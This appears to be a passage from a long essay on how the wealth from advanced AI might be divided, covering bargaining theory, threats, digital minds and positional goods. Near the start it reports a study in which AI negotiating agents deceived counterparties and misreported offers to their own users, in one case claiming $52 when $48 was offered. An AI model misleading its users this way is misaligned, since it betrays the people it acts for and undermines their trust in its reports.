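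The most important skill for moral trade is finding exchanges in which each side gives up what it values less, and the evidence on this skill is less encouraging. Qian and Zhu (2026) found that groups of people and groups of leading language models achieved similar total gains in the same bargaining games. The models did so by making cautious offers that other models usually accepted. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood it but didn't reliably use it to get better terms, and the opening offers strongly influenced the final agreements. Making agents say what they wanted in return for each concession didn't make the agreements more efficient.

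*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent negotiates better when it can consult its user. The study ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games. The users were simulated, and the same model negotiated for both sides. The side with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. The largest increases came in games about a price or the division of a sum of money, where one side gains at the other's expense. There was no significant change in the two games where both sides could gain by exchanging items they valued differently.

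Agents with a user also misled the other side more often, and in 14.3 per cent of games they misbehaved towards the user as well. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the real offer was $48. So Victoria would need to trust both Paul and her own delegate.

None of these experiments involved moral disagreements or anything close to superintelligence, and better models may overcome many of these weaknesses. Unequal ability is harder to dismiss, because some delegates could still outbargain others even if all were superhuman. In the example with ten galaxies, the small group could score 4 or barely more than 1, depending on the quality of its delegate.

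### If nobody makes harmful threats

Some parties might use threats to extract concessions, which could destroy much of the value of any settlement. Forethought thinks that if a settlement can prevent such threats, trade would give people with satiable views most of what they want. It expects people with linear views to get less than that unless their views are unusually compatible with one another.

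How far short they fall depends on what they control before trading. Forethought guesses that altruists would be roughly ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 100 were an altruist, altruists would then be about a tenth of the people with linear preferences. If the people with linear preferences held nearly all resources in equal shares, the altruists would have about 10 per cent of what they could use. A perfect hybrid with one other group of the same size would raise that to 20 per cent. The altruists would first have to agree with one another, and Forethought doubts that they would. If nobody powerful holds a view, its supporters might have nothing to trade.

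Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the Forethought essay with William MacAskill, later discussed these hopes with readers in a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. He described one optimistic position, that people with other values will leave room for yours because each side can give the other what it wants while giving up little. He thought this less tenable than it first appears, but "not totally doomed". He also warned against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value must be bleak, since even one worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could be far better than the world today.

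## Better off compared with what?

A group that controls nothing has nothing to offer in a moral trade, and what a party gets from any settlement depends partly on what it starts with. In most of the earlier examples, A and B started with equal shares. Suppose instead that A holds 0.9 units today and B holds 0.1, and that AI again raises the total to 1,000.

A split of 900 to 100 would make A and B each a thousand times richer and keep their relative wealth the same. An even split would make A 556 times richer and B 5,000 times richer. Both splits are Pareto improvements on today's holdings, but B gets five times as much from the even split.

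Drexler seems comfortable with the 900–100 split. In his 2018 talk, he said that strong AI and enough resources could end poverty "while preserving relative wealth", though he described this as possible, not as required by fairness. He also called for a "reasonable division of gains" without explaining which divisions are reasonable. On his logarithmic measure, the 900–100 split looks equal because each party gains ln(1,000), or 6.91, even though A gains 899.1 units and B gains 99.9.

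### What each party could get without a deal

Nash bargaining picks the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains, measured from the *disagreement point*, which is what each party would get without a deal. John Nash, who proposed this solution in 1950, showed that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: no other available deal is better for both parties, parties in identical positions get identical gains, rescaling one party's utility doesn't change the deal, and removing an option they would not have chosen doesn't change it either.

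Suppose that A and B have logarithmic utility and would both stay at today's holdings without a deal. If A gets *x*, the solution maximises

ln(*x* ÷ 0.9) × ln((1,000 − *x*) ÷ 0.1).

At a 900–100 split, A's and B's gains are both 6.91. Moving one unit from A to B would lower A's gain by about 0.016 per cent and raise B's by about 0.14 per cent, so their product would rise. Further transfers keep raising it until the split reaches about 565–435. B starts with a tenth of the wealth and ends with more than two-fifths because the total grows so much. If the total rose only to 1.5, A would still get about 80 per cent.

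The result changes completely if A could reach 800 without B's help while B stayed at 0.1:

| Without a deal, A and B get | Utility | A's share of the deal | B's share of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Logarithmic | 565 | 435 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Linear | 500.4 | 499.6 |
| 800 and 0.1 | Linear | 900 | 100 |
| 800 and 0.1 | Logarithmic | 968 | 32 |

With linear utility, each party gets what it could have had alone plus half of whatever the deal adds. When A can reach 800 alone, the deal adds about 200, so A ends up with 900. This matches the split that preserves today's proportions, but only by coincidence, since A would get almost the same if it owned only 0.1 today.

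Switching from linear to logarithmic utility lowers B's share by about 13 per cent if both would otherwise stay at today's holdings, and by about two-thirds if A can reach 800 alone. In the second case, A would lose little without a deal but B would lose nearly everything, so B will accept very little. Today's holdings are the same in all four rows, but B's share of the deal ranges from 32 to almost 500.

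A might be able to reach 800 alone if AI could do the work that B's people do now. The political scientist Douglas Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, noted that consensus enforces itself when any member can deny everyone else the benefits by leaving, as in an alliance between rough equals. It doesn't enforce itself in a nation state, partly because the state can replace people who refuse to cooperate. Cheap artificial labour would make them much easier to replace.

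### Does the Pareto test favour whoever is ahead?

The Pareto test ignores how A came to own 0.9 units. Suppose that A and B had 0.5 each until last week, when A stole 0.4 from B. Giving it back would leave A worse off than today, so it would not be a Pareto improvement. If the settlement preserves today's proportions, the theft is eventually worth 400 units to A. It is worth about 65 under Nash's solution with logarithmic utility, and only the original 0.4 if the parties divide the growth equally. Anyone who expects a proportional settlement therefore has a strong reason to grab what they can before holdings are measured.

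Political theorists have argued about this problem for decades in connection with unanimous voting. If people vote only for their own interests, a proposal that everyone supports must make everyone better off. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave unanimity a special place in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, available on Econlib, they imagine a driller with more modern equipment than most of his neighbours. He might welcome collective limits on drilling, because other people's drilling imposes costs on him. But a majority could also impose costs on him, for instance by setting his quota too low for his machines. He can be sure of avoiding all such costs only if every decision needs his consent.

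A veto would protect B's 0.1 as well as A's 0.9, which matters to people with little to lose. But it also stops anyone from taking some of A's wealth to help B. Rae complained that this kind of rule entitles him to keep his "twenty-seventh fur coat" even if someone else's sick child needs food. People outside the left have complained too, including the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, who called the unanimity rule "a fallacious support for the status quo" (quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*).

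But a veto doesn't always preserve the status quo. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed a system which, as Rae reads it, required unanimity to continue public spending as well as to increase it, so one objector could end an existing programme. A veto protects whatever outcome follows when someone says no. It protects the companies if they may keep whatever their AI produces unless everyone agrees otherwise. But if nobody may deploy the technology until everyone agrees on how to share the proceeds, the holder of 0.1 can block the whole expansion, and A's disagreement point falls from 800 to 0.9.

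Buchanan's defenders say that critics misread him. According to The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017), he emphasised unanimity for choosing a constitution but allowed majority voting for everyday decisions under it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks he wanted every taxpayer to have a veto over every budget. It helps less with a once-and-for-all division of the wealth from AI, which would be much more like a constitution than a budget. The foreword to Econlib's *The Calculus of Consent* argues that history has refuted early reviewers who called the book conservative, because it inspired many studies of alternatives to ordinary majority rule. That influence doesn't show that a unanimity rule would treat people who start with nothing fairly.

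Rae accepted that majority voting can also miss changes that would benefit everyone, and that it encourages strategic voting. He thought that, for anyone who takes consent seriously, agreement by all but one person is no different in kind from majority rule or even dictatorship. This is awkward for Drexler, who asks only that almost everyone gain.

Whoever drafts the proposals also has an advantage. Rae observed that an elite doesn't need bad motives to get its way, because it only has to look for options that suit it. In the example, any split that leaves A with between 0.9 and 999.9 units passes the Pareto test, so A could sincerely offer B one improvement after another without ever suggesting an even split.

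### Cohen and the kidnapper

Perhaps the baseline should be an equal division. John Rawls used that baseline to defend some inequalities, in an argument that Brian Barry later reconstructed in two steps. First, nobody deserves the talents they were born with, so a fair division starts out equal. Second, if some inequality would make everyone better off, it would be irrational to refuse it.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought the second step gave up too much. Cohen (1995), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality*, compared three distributions, illustrated here with made-up incomes:

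| Arrangement | Each talented person | Each other person |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay, ordinary effort | 5 | 5 |
| Extra pay for the talented, who work more productively | 10 | 6 |
| Equal pay, with the same extra productivity | 8 | 8 |

Moving from the first row to either the second or the third makes everyone better off, but only the third keeps everyone equal. In Cohen's view, the third row is usually out of reach only because the talented would choose not to be as productive for equal pay (Bertram 2009, *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (2)*).

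Cohen's earlier lectures, *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991), compared this to a kidnapper's argument. The kidnapper argues that children should be with their parents, and that this child will not come home unless the parents pay, so they should pay. A family friend could decently give this advice, but the kidnapper could not, because he is the one who makes the child's return depend on payment. Cohen acknowledged major differences between holding a hostage and withholding labour, but thought that in both cases we can ask the speaker to justify the fact he relies on. If A owns the AI and tells B that the expansion will happen only if A keeps 900 units, B can ask why A wouldn't go ahead for 500.

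In *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*, Fisher and McClennen (2011) reply that equality is still irrational. They argue that if the third row is feasible, there must be a further arrangement that makes the talented better off and leaves the others at 8. But if talented people are already as productive at 8 as they would be at 10, paying them more creates no extra output to fund the raise. In a footnote, Cohen allows that such an arrangement could exist, but only because of the few inequalities that don't depend on anyone's will. Barry's stronger reply to this kind of objection is that freedom to choose an occupation is a basic liberty, so a just society can't force a gifted surgeon to operate for ordinary pay. Cohen could accept this and still say that the surgeon ought to choose to do so.

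Cohen's objection also loses force as people become richer. The egalitarians he defended were angry that some people were badly off while others were very well off. He wrote that they had "no strong opinion about inequality at millionaire/billionaire levels". If 100 units gave everyone in B an excellent life, these egalitarians might not mind that A had 900, though they would mind if A reached 900 by leaving B at 0.1.

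Equality is not a neutral baseline either. Bertram reports that the philosopher Susan Hurley asked why an equal starting point should be any less arbitrary than an unequal one. He concludes that egalitarians need a positive argument for equality and can't assume it is what remains once they remove undeserved advantages. People who start from today's holdings also need an argument for their baseline.

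### The case for starting from the present

One argument is that sudden changes in who owns what are dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues list *continuity* among the things that matter more than usual in a transition to superintelligence. They want enough order and institutional stability for people to make deals, including the insurance deals described earlier. They also want to avoid unnecessary *concentration*, in which wealth or influence becomes more unequal, and unnecessary *permutation*, in which future wealth is less closely tied to present wealth.

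Bostrom and colleagues give an extreme example of permutation, in which everyone puts their name into an urn, draws someone else's and takes over that person's holdings. The poor would gain from this on average. But people who favour redistribution usually want smaller gaps between rich and poor, and would not be satisfied if a few poor people swapped places with a few rich ones. Bostrom and colleagues also admit that someone might value continuity simply because she expects to lose from a reshuffle.

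Continuity is a better argument against letting A take 999 units than against an even split. The even split would weaken the link between present and future wealth, but it would reduce inequality without anyone having to give up what they have now. Phasing it in gradually could also preserve order.

Peace is a stronger reason to respect the position of the powerful. A state that expects to lose its existing wealth may fight to keep it. That risk justifies guaranteeing A its 0.9 units, a tiny concession out of 1,000, but it justifies giving A 900 only if A could do nearly as well without B's agreement. In that case A's power justifies the larger share, and today's distribution of wealth matters only as a rough guide to that power. A settlement that ignored A's power might be fairer, but it wouldn't last.

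The most modest defence treats the Pareto test as a minimum. The parties would first ensure that nobody ends up poorer than today, then divide the rest by some other principle. For example, if A and B start with 0.9 and 0.1 units and share the other 999 equally, they end up with 500.4 and 499.6. Rawls similarly observed that everyone can gain from an equal starting point in "indefinitely many ways" and that we need a conception of justice to choose among them.

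This defence works only if the parties keep using today's baseline. Suppose they accept 900–100 as a first step and plan to redistribute later. If they then apply the Pareto test again with 900–100 as the new baseline, an even split would fail because A would lose 400 units. So B should not accept 900–100 in the expectation of later redistribution unless A has already agreed to it.

Today's holdings may also be too low a minimum. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would die if superintelligence destroyed humanity. They argue that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits to compensate for the risk. If she had a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, she would need 11 per cent more than she has today if things went well to break even on average, and considerably more if she was risk-averse. A settlement that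 leaves her with exactly what she has now if things go well would therefore make her worse off when judged in advance, even if the disaster never happened.

### Paying someone not to do harm

A party can deliberately change the baseline by making a threat. Suppose A and B have 500 units each, and A credibly threatens to wreck B's economy, which would leave A with 450 and B with 10. Many deals would leave both better off than that outcome. With linear utility, Nash's bargaining solution would give A 720 and B 280.

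Paying leaves B 270 units better off than the threatened outcome would, so the payment is a Pareto improvement on that outcome. But it also leaves B 220 units worse off than before, and by that comparison it is extortion. Fisher and McClennen argue that justice requires a model of bargaining that does not reward parties according to their power to threaten. To apply such a model, however, we would need to know what would have happened without the threat.

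Choosing what to compare against can be difficult. Refusing to share a new medicine and poisoning a rival's water both leave the rival worse off than a deal would, but only the poisoning leaves them worse off than if the poisoner had never existed. It helps to ask whether someone would carry out the harm even if it could not influence anyone. In an example from Forethought, Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob, who cares about animals, gives her resources. If she has no other reason to mistreat them, Bob is worse off because Alice exists, whether or not he gives her the resources.

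The iron-clad contracts that might make promises believable could also make threats believable. Alice might bind herself to carry out the cruelty if Bob refuses, hoping she will never have to. But Bob might have bound himself never to pay. If neither learns of the other's commitment in time, the animals suffer and neither Alice nor Bob gains.

Forethought thinks that even a small number of such cases could ruin an otherwise good future. Its verdicts depend on whether value has a ceiling and on how goods and bads combine. The table gives its view of the prospects for a mostly great future if threats that people carry out use a small but meaningful fraction of resources:

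| Moral view | A mostly great future is |
|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, goods and bads count together, and bads do not weigh heavily | Likely |
| Value has a ceiling, goods and bads count together, and bads weigh heavily | Unlikely |
| Value has a ceiling, and goods and bads count separately | Unlikely |
| Value has no ceiling, and bads do not weigh heavily | Uncertain |
| Value has no ceiling, and bads weigh heavily | Unlikely |

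If bads weigh a hundred times as much as goods, using 1 per cent of resources to create misery would outweigh using the other 99 per cent to create happiness. When goods and bads count separately, a large future could reach both the ceiling for good and the floor for bad, so its total value would be zero at most. Forethought expects trade to fall short only on linear views if nobody carries out threats. If some threats are carried out, it expects trade to succeed on only one kind of view in the table, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find implausible.

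Threats can also do damage even when nobody carries them out. Decent people may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Forethought isn't sure that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that the system would last. It also says it hasn't studied the subject in depth. Little public research exists, partly because writing about threats can make them more likely.

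### Those who do not bargain

Nash's formula includes only the parties who are bargaining. If a third party has interests but no power to refuse a deal, A and B still end up with 565 and 435, and the third party gets nothing.

Forethought argues that much moral progress came from people who could campaign for themselves through strikes, protests and persuasion. Chickens can't do this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Chickens also can't reject a deal that makes both a farmer and a supermarket richer. That deal might not be a Pareto improvement if we counted the chickens, though we would still have to choose a baseline for birds that wouldn't exist without the farm.

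Bostrom and colleagues point out that digital minds might suffer invisibly inside a processor, without a face or voice to arouse sympathy, and that it may be unclear what counts as mistreating them. Forethought adds that designers could make minds that never complain and genuinely enjoy servitude. Such minds would judge that they had lost nothing, so their treatment would pass the Pareto test even though it might still be wrong.

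Giving digital minds votes would be complicated, because anyone who could copy them could create supporters. Bostrom and colleagues say that a democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let people buy influence by making copies. One solution they mention is to divide a person's voting rights between her and any minds she creates.

Future people can't negotiate either. The choice of settlement also affects who meets and has children, so many people born under a bad settlement would probably never have existed under a good one, and the bad one doesn't make them worse off in the ordinary sense. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. Because of it, a strict Pareto test could approve a plan that enriched everyone alive and left their descendants a miserable world.

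People who take part in a bargain can speak for those who are absent. For example, a minority that cares about digital minds could pay others to treat those minds well, as in the earlier discussion of moral trade. But the digital minds would be protected only to the extent that, and for as long as, the minority could afford to pay and was willing to.

### A baseline that never expires

Ownership of property has rarely been permanent. Heirs divide estates, governments change taxes and revolutions redistribute land. These changes can be terrible, but they also mean that an unfair division doesn't have to last for ever.

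AI might change that. Bostrom and colleagues note that automated security could let a regime survive without support from the public or even other elites. They add that capital is easier than talent to pass on to children, and that people who live much longer could keep it themselves. An AI system that enforced a 900–100 split might preserve it long after everyone had forgotten why A deserved 900. If the rule preserved proportions and the total grew from 1,000 units to a million, A would get another 899,100.

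The problem would be worse if changing the rule required everyone's consent, because A could always refuse. People born later would also have to live under an agreement they never made. Rae quotes the philosopher William Godwin, who rejected the idea that an ancestor's promise could bind him: "Surely not upon the contract into which my father entered before I was born?" Forethought worries about early lock-in more generally, because the people making the crucial decisions may be unable to bring about a very good future even if they try.

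Forethought's proposed answer is *viatopia*, a stage at which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. It compares humanity to lost adventurers who may not know where they should end up but can still see the sense in climbing to higher ground. Viatopia differs from utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal, and from "protopianism", the futurist Kevin Kelly's term for solving urgent problems as they arise. A viatopian society would try to preserve a wide range of possible futures and help people reflect on their values before choosing among them.

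In the example, this suggests guaranteeing A and B perhaps 10 units each and leaving the other 980 to be allocated later. Both would already be far richer than today, B by a factor of 100. If they later discovered that digital minds could suffer, or that A had acquired its wealth by fraud, they could take this into account without taking anything away from either.

But a society can't leave everything open. Forethought also wants viatopian institutions to be hard to overturn, so some rules would have to be very hard to change. The sensible candidates are guarantees that protect people from ruin and rules that prevent anyone from seizing the undecided resources. Even these would reflect the judgement of whoever wrote them, and someone would have to look after the 980 units in the meantime.

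Waiting would also affect the eventual bargain. Forethought notes that the outcome depends on how power is distributed at the time and on what would happen without an agreement, and both can change while people reflect. If A used the delay to become strong enough to take 800 units alone, the promise to keep the future open would be worth little to B. A would also have less reason to make that promise, so the best time to seek it is before anyone becomes that strong.

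## Does abundance help people who want to rank above others?

Some people judge how well off they are by comparing themselves with their neighbours. However rich a society becomes, only one of its members can be the richest, and nobody can move up the ranking without moving someone else down.

The economist John Maynard Keynes raised this difficulty in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and that humanity might then have solved the "economic problem" of getting enough to live on. But he distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they feel only if meeting them "lifts us above" other people. He thought relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general level of wealth.

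His prediction therefore covered only absolute needs. He hoped that a change in morals would deal with the rest. Once society no longer needed people to pile up wealth, it would see the love of money for its own sake as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". Some people would still chase wealth, but nobody would have to applaud them. This might discourage someone who wants money in order to be admired, though they could compete for whatever people admired next.

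### Rank, power and things nobody can copy

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) and used it more broadly than this discussion has so far. The definition that Donald Hirsch quotes in *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on* includes anything "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense", and anything that crowding spoils. A blog post, *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth* (2016), illustrates his argument with the example that every American family might own a car, but they can't all have a holiday home in the Hamptons or a child at Harvard.

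Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch's concept is about goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, which is different from wanting to outrank people. A woman might love a Rembrandt without caring who else owns one. A perfect copy would do if she loves how it looks. If she wants the original, growth can't produce another, but she could share it with a rival by lending it to a museum for half the year. Two people who both want to be the best chess player in town can't share that position. Some places are as hard to replace as the Rembrandt, and when people hold them sacred, offers of money can make disputes over them worse.

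Power over others is a further problem because it requires someone to obey. Many people now take orders because they need the wages. If everyone had a secure income, a man who enjoyed giving orders might find fewer people willing to take them, and abundance would leave him worse off by his own judgement. Commanding machines may not satisfy him if he wants to command people, and he might then turn to force.

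Philosophers who expect technology to solve almost everything else accept that some of these limits would remain. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a world in which superintelligence has arrived safely, society governs it well and human labour is obsolete. He calls the most extreme version "plastic", because its inhabitants can reshape almost anything at will. Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that Bostrom makes an exception for positional goods, such as coming first in a contest.

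People may still enjoy competing with one another even if AI systems beat everyone at art and sport, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*. Chess supports this, since people still compete for the world title even though computers have long beaten the best human players. The article also says that Bostrom sees some competition as a coordination failure, which everyone could escape by agreeing to stop. Such an agreement would suit people who compete only to avoid falling behind, but not those who enjoy being ahead.

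### What growth is worth to someone who compares

Drexler's model can be extended to parties who care about one another's wealth. Suppose each party's utility is

*u* = ln(own holdings) − *a* × ln(average holdings),

where *a* measures how much the general level of wealth matters to it. If *a* is 0, this is Drexler's logarithmic utility. If *a* is 1, a party cares only about the ratio between its own holdings and the average.

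A and B start with 0.5 units each, and the total grows from 1 to 1,000. If they share it equally, their own holdings and the average both grow a thousandfold, so each one's utility changes by ln(1,000) − *a* × ln(1,000), or 6.91 × (1 − *a*). If A takes 900 units instead, B gets 100, which is 200 times what it had. B's utility changes by ln(200) − *a* × ln(1,000), or 5.30 − 6.91*a*. This is negative if *a* is more than about 0.77, so B would prefer the old world.

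The last column of the table gives the chance of winning above which A should fight rather than accept half, assuming that a fight either wins A 90 per cent or wrecks the growth and returns both sides to 0.5.

| *a* | Gain from equal shares | B's gain from a 10% share | A fights if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6.91 | +5.30 | 92% |
| 0.5 | +3.45 | +1.84 | 85% |
| 0.9 | +0.69 | −0.92 | 54% |
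| 1 | 0 | −1.61 | 0 |

When *a* is 1, a thousandfold increase affects utility only through how the parties divide it. B's loss of 1.61 is the same as it would be if A took 90 per cent of a total that hadn't grown. A also loses nothing if fighting destroys the growth, since the two sides would only be equal again, so it should fight however small its chance of winning.

Faster growth helps if *a* is below 1. B gains from a 10 per cent share if the total grows by a factor of more than 5<sup>1/(1 − *a*)</sup>. That factor is 25 when *a* is 0.5 and nearly ten million when *a* is 0.9.

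In two sentences on positional goods, Drexler accepts that the value people place on status can hinder agreement, but thinks vast growth can reduce the problem "to some degree", because everyone can have a high standard of living despite large differences in wealth. This is a fair answer for someone whose *a* is 0.5, who would be much better off even with a tenth of the total, but it doesn't help someone whose *a* is 0.9. If everyone's relative wealth stayed the same, a party whose *a* is 1 would be no worse off, so the change could pass the Pareto test, but that party would have no reason to support it.

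Drexler leaves the wish for power over others as an unsolved problem, and his second sentence connects it with security between unequal parties. He is right to treat this wish separately from the wish for status, because B can live well on 100 units while A has 900, but B can't be free if A rules B.

### How much do people care about relative position?

In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 faculty, students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds in which money bought the same amount. They would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 in the first, and $100,000 while others earned $200,000 in the second. About half chose the first, giving up half their possible income to earn more than others.

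Under the formula above, anyone whose *a* is greater than a third should make that choice. The survey therefore suggests that comparison matters a lot to many people, but it can't show how many of them have an *a* above 0.77.

The formula also predicts that people would answer the same way if all the incomes were four times higher, but they may not. In a similar survey, according to figures a reader quoted on Overcoming Bias, 33 per cent chose to be ahead at the original incomes and 48 per cent at the higher ones. If that pattern is general, people care more about rank as they get richer, which weakens the abundance argument.

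How much people say they care about rank also depends on the good. According to Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, people in the 1998 survey cared most about rank in attractiveness and intelligence, and least about rank in holiday time. In a 2005 follow-up, Solnick and Hemenway found that health and safety were among the goods for which rank mattered least. So even someone who resents a neighbour's bigger house may welcome a cure that the neighbour gets too.

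Critics doubt that such choices reveal much. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* presents new surveys and argues that people don't want to give up real income for a higher rank, and that their actual decisions show this. For example, many people leave respected positions in poor countries for low-status ones in rich countries, although they may still compare themselves with the people they left behind.

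Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) used Americans' reports of their own happiness rather than hypothetical choices. It interviewed the same people several years apart and matched their answers to average earnings in their local areas, which each had at least 100,000 residents. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as an equally large fall in a person's own income, which would put *a* close to 1. The effect was stronger for people who spent more time with their neighbours.

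*Where the streets have no name*, a later study of the United States, found no such effect. It used census and tax data and found that incomes in the surrounding area made no difference to people's well-being after accounting for their own incomes. In a related experiment, people were much more likely to compare themselves with family, friends, coworkers and people of their own age than with people in the same street or town. Luttmer may therefore have been wrong about neighbours but right that comparison with others affects well-being. *Income and Happiness in the United States* compared people with others of a similar age and found that relative income mattered more than absolute income, though both mattered.

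### Do countries become happier as they become richer?

If people care mainly about relative income, growth that reaches everyone should do little for average happiness. In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that happiness didn't seem to rise as the country's economy grew. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) defends an updated version of this claim, which O'Connor and Easterlin tested on data from up to 123 countries. They found no meaningful long-run link between a country's growth rate and the change in its happiness. Even their largest estimate implies that an extra percentage point of annual growth would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point.

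Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, reached the opposite conclusion from several datasets covering many decades. They found that happiness rose with growth, and they found no income level beyond which further growth stopped helping. They also found that the happiness gap between rich and poor countries was similar to the gap between people within one country whose incomes differed as much. If *a* were 0.5, doubling one person's income should raise her happiness twice as much as doubling everyone's. The similar gaps therefore suggest that *a* is small, although rich countries may be happier partly for other reasons, such as better institutions.

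O'Connor replies that many critics confuse long-run growth with recovery from a recession. Happiness falls in a slump and recovers afterwards, so a short data series can make growth look more helpful than it is. Data from formerly communist countries can mislead in a similar way, because many surveys there began after the collapse and recorded only the recovery. He also disputes the common view that growth makes people happier in poor countries but not in rich ones, a conclusion that Economics Observatory's *Does getting richer make people happier?* draws from other recent research. Nigeria's income per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, but average life satisfaction fell.

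The surveys may understate progress. Someone who gave her life seven out of ten in 1955 might rate the same life five today because her standard for a seven has risen. Prati and Senik's *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* corrects for such changes by using people's ratings of their past lives as well as their present ones. On the corrected scale, Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. The correction depends on how accurately people remember the past, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

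Even if Easterlin was right about the facts, comparison might not be the cause. O'Connor mentions other possible explanations, including pollution, declining trust and people getting used to what they have. He also cites research in which happiness was more likely to rise alongside growth when inequality was stable or falling. That is a reason to prefer an equal split to one that leaves B with a tenth.

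The evidence for the paradox also comes from growth on an ordinary scale. An extra percentage point of growth a year for a century multiplies income by about 2.7. If the largest estimate held for a thousandfold increase in income, happiness would rise by almost seven points, which would put many people above the top of a ten-point scale. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but it shows that weak effects in the data are compatible with large gains from the growth Drexler has in mind.

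### Losing out without envy

A person can also lose from other people's wealth without minding their success. Suppose B wants only manufactured goods and a stretch of beach, and neither party cares what the other has. Each spends a fraction *a* of its income on beach and the rest on goods. The supply of goods grows a thousandfold, but the beach stays the same size.

Since everyone spends the same fraction of income on beach, its price rises in line with average income. The amount B can buy therefore depends on B's income divided by the average. Leaving out constants, B's utility is

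(1 − *a*) × ln(own income) + *a* × ln(own income ÷ average income),

which simplifies to ln(own income) − *a* × ln(average income). This is the formula for a party that compares itself with others, but here *a* is only the share of its budget that goes on things nobody can make more of. If B started with half the beach and ends up with a tenth of all income, it has 200 times as much money but faces a price 1,000 times as high, so it can afford only a fifth of the beach it had.

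With *a* at 0.3, B would still be far better off, because it gains so much in other goods. But *a* may rise with wealth. Hirsch argued that as people become richer, scarce goods make up a growing part of what they want, and The Economist suggests that this could continue after AGI, with housing absorbing much of the new wealth. If people eventually had all the manufactured goods they could use, they would spend almost everything on scarce ones, and *a* would approach 1. *Standing on each other's shoulders?* (Gershuny 1978) argues that Hirsch took this much too far by treating growth as nothing more than a rise in the price of scarce goods. Growth has also brought vaccines and warm houses, which is a reason to agree with Gershuny, at least about growth so far.

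Wealth can also buy influence. If A and B go to court, or campaign on opposite sides of a referendum, A can spend nine times as much on lawyers, advertising or AI systems that do the same work. B may be richer than any campaigner in history and still lose, so it has reason to object even if it doesn't envy A.

The economist Robert Frank similarly argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that competition over position often does large, tangible harm to people who can't easily avoid it. If places at a good school go to families who live nearby, for instance, parents who don't care about status still have to bid against richer ones for a house. This answers the objection that hurt feelings seem a poor reason to stop someone getting rich, which draws on John Stuart Mill's view that society should restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Frank proposes treating spending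 on position like pollution and charging for it.

### More contests to win

A society could let more people come first by having more rankings. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150, where everyone else sinks only one. The man and his neighbours think he is very good, until the professional player Jerry West comes along. Nozick concluded that self-esteem depends on comparison, and that making people equal in one respect would only make other differences matter more to them. He thought a society could best avoid widespread differences in self-esteem if its members disagreed about which abilities matter.

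If people disagree about which rankings matter, many more of them could be satisfied with their rank, even though each ranking is still zero-sum. Suppose people's positions in different rankings are unrelated, and each person cares only about the one in which she does best. With a single ranking, the average person is ahead of half the population. With nine rankings, her best result puts her ahead of 90 per cent on average, and with 99 rankings, ahead of 99 per cent.

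The economist Vlad Tarko presents a theoretical model in which markets tend to split the most harmful status hierarchies into competing ones, while governments often protect a single dominant hierarchy. The abstract of his paper appears in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025). Some contests also help outsiders. *Some status games are worth playing*, a blog post on the work of the economist Roger Congleton, gives the example of scientists who compete for prestige and produce knowledge for everyone else.

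But Congleton also distinguishes contests within small groups from contests across a whole society, which in modern capitalist societies include those for wealth, education and influence. A champion gardener may not care that she is poor, but she can't opt out of a system in which richer people set house prices and choose governments. Esteem also has to come from other people, and if everyone values only the contest they do best in, the gardener's neighbours may not admire her gardening.

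Virtual worlds could remove even that limit by giving each person a world in which AI characters treat her as the greatest living poet or general. This would satisfy someone who wants the experience of being admired, but not someone who wants real people to admire her. If the characters were conscious, she would rank first only because someone had created minds to rank below her.

Whoever ran a shared virtual world would also have reasons to keep people competing. *Allocating Positional Goods* (Xiao 2024) studies how a seller should price things that people buy partly for rank, such as luxury goods and priority services. Under a standard condition, the seller makes the most money by putting buyers who would pay different amounts on different levels, and may also exclude some people. A company that sold status could therefore profit from creating finer distinctions, even if they didn't make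 its customers happier.

### Should a settlement count the wish to outrank others?

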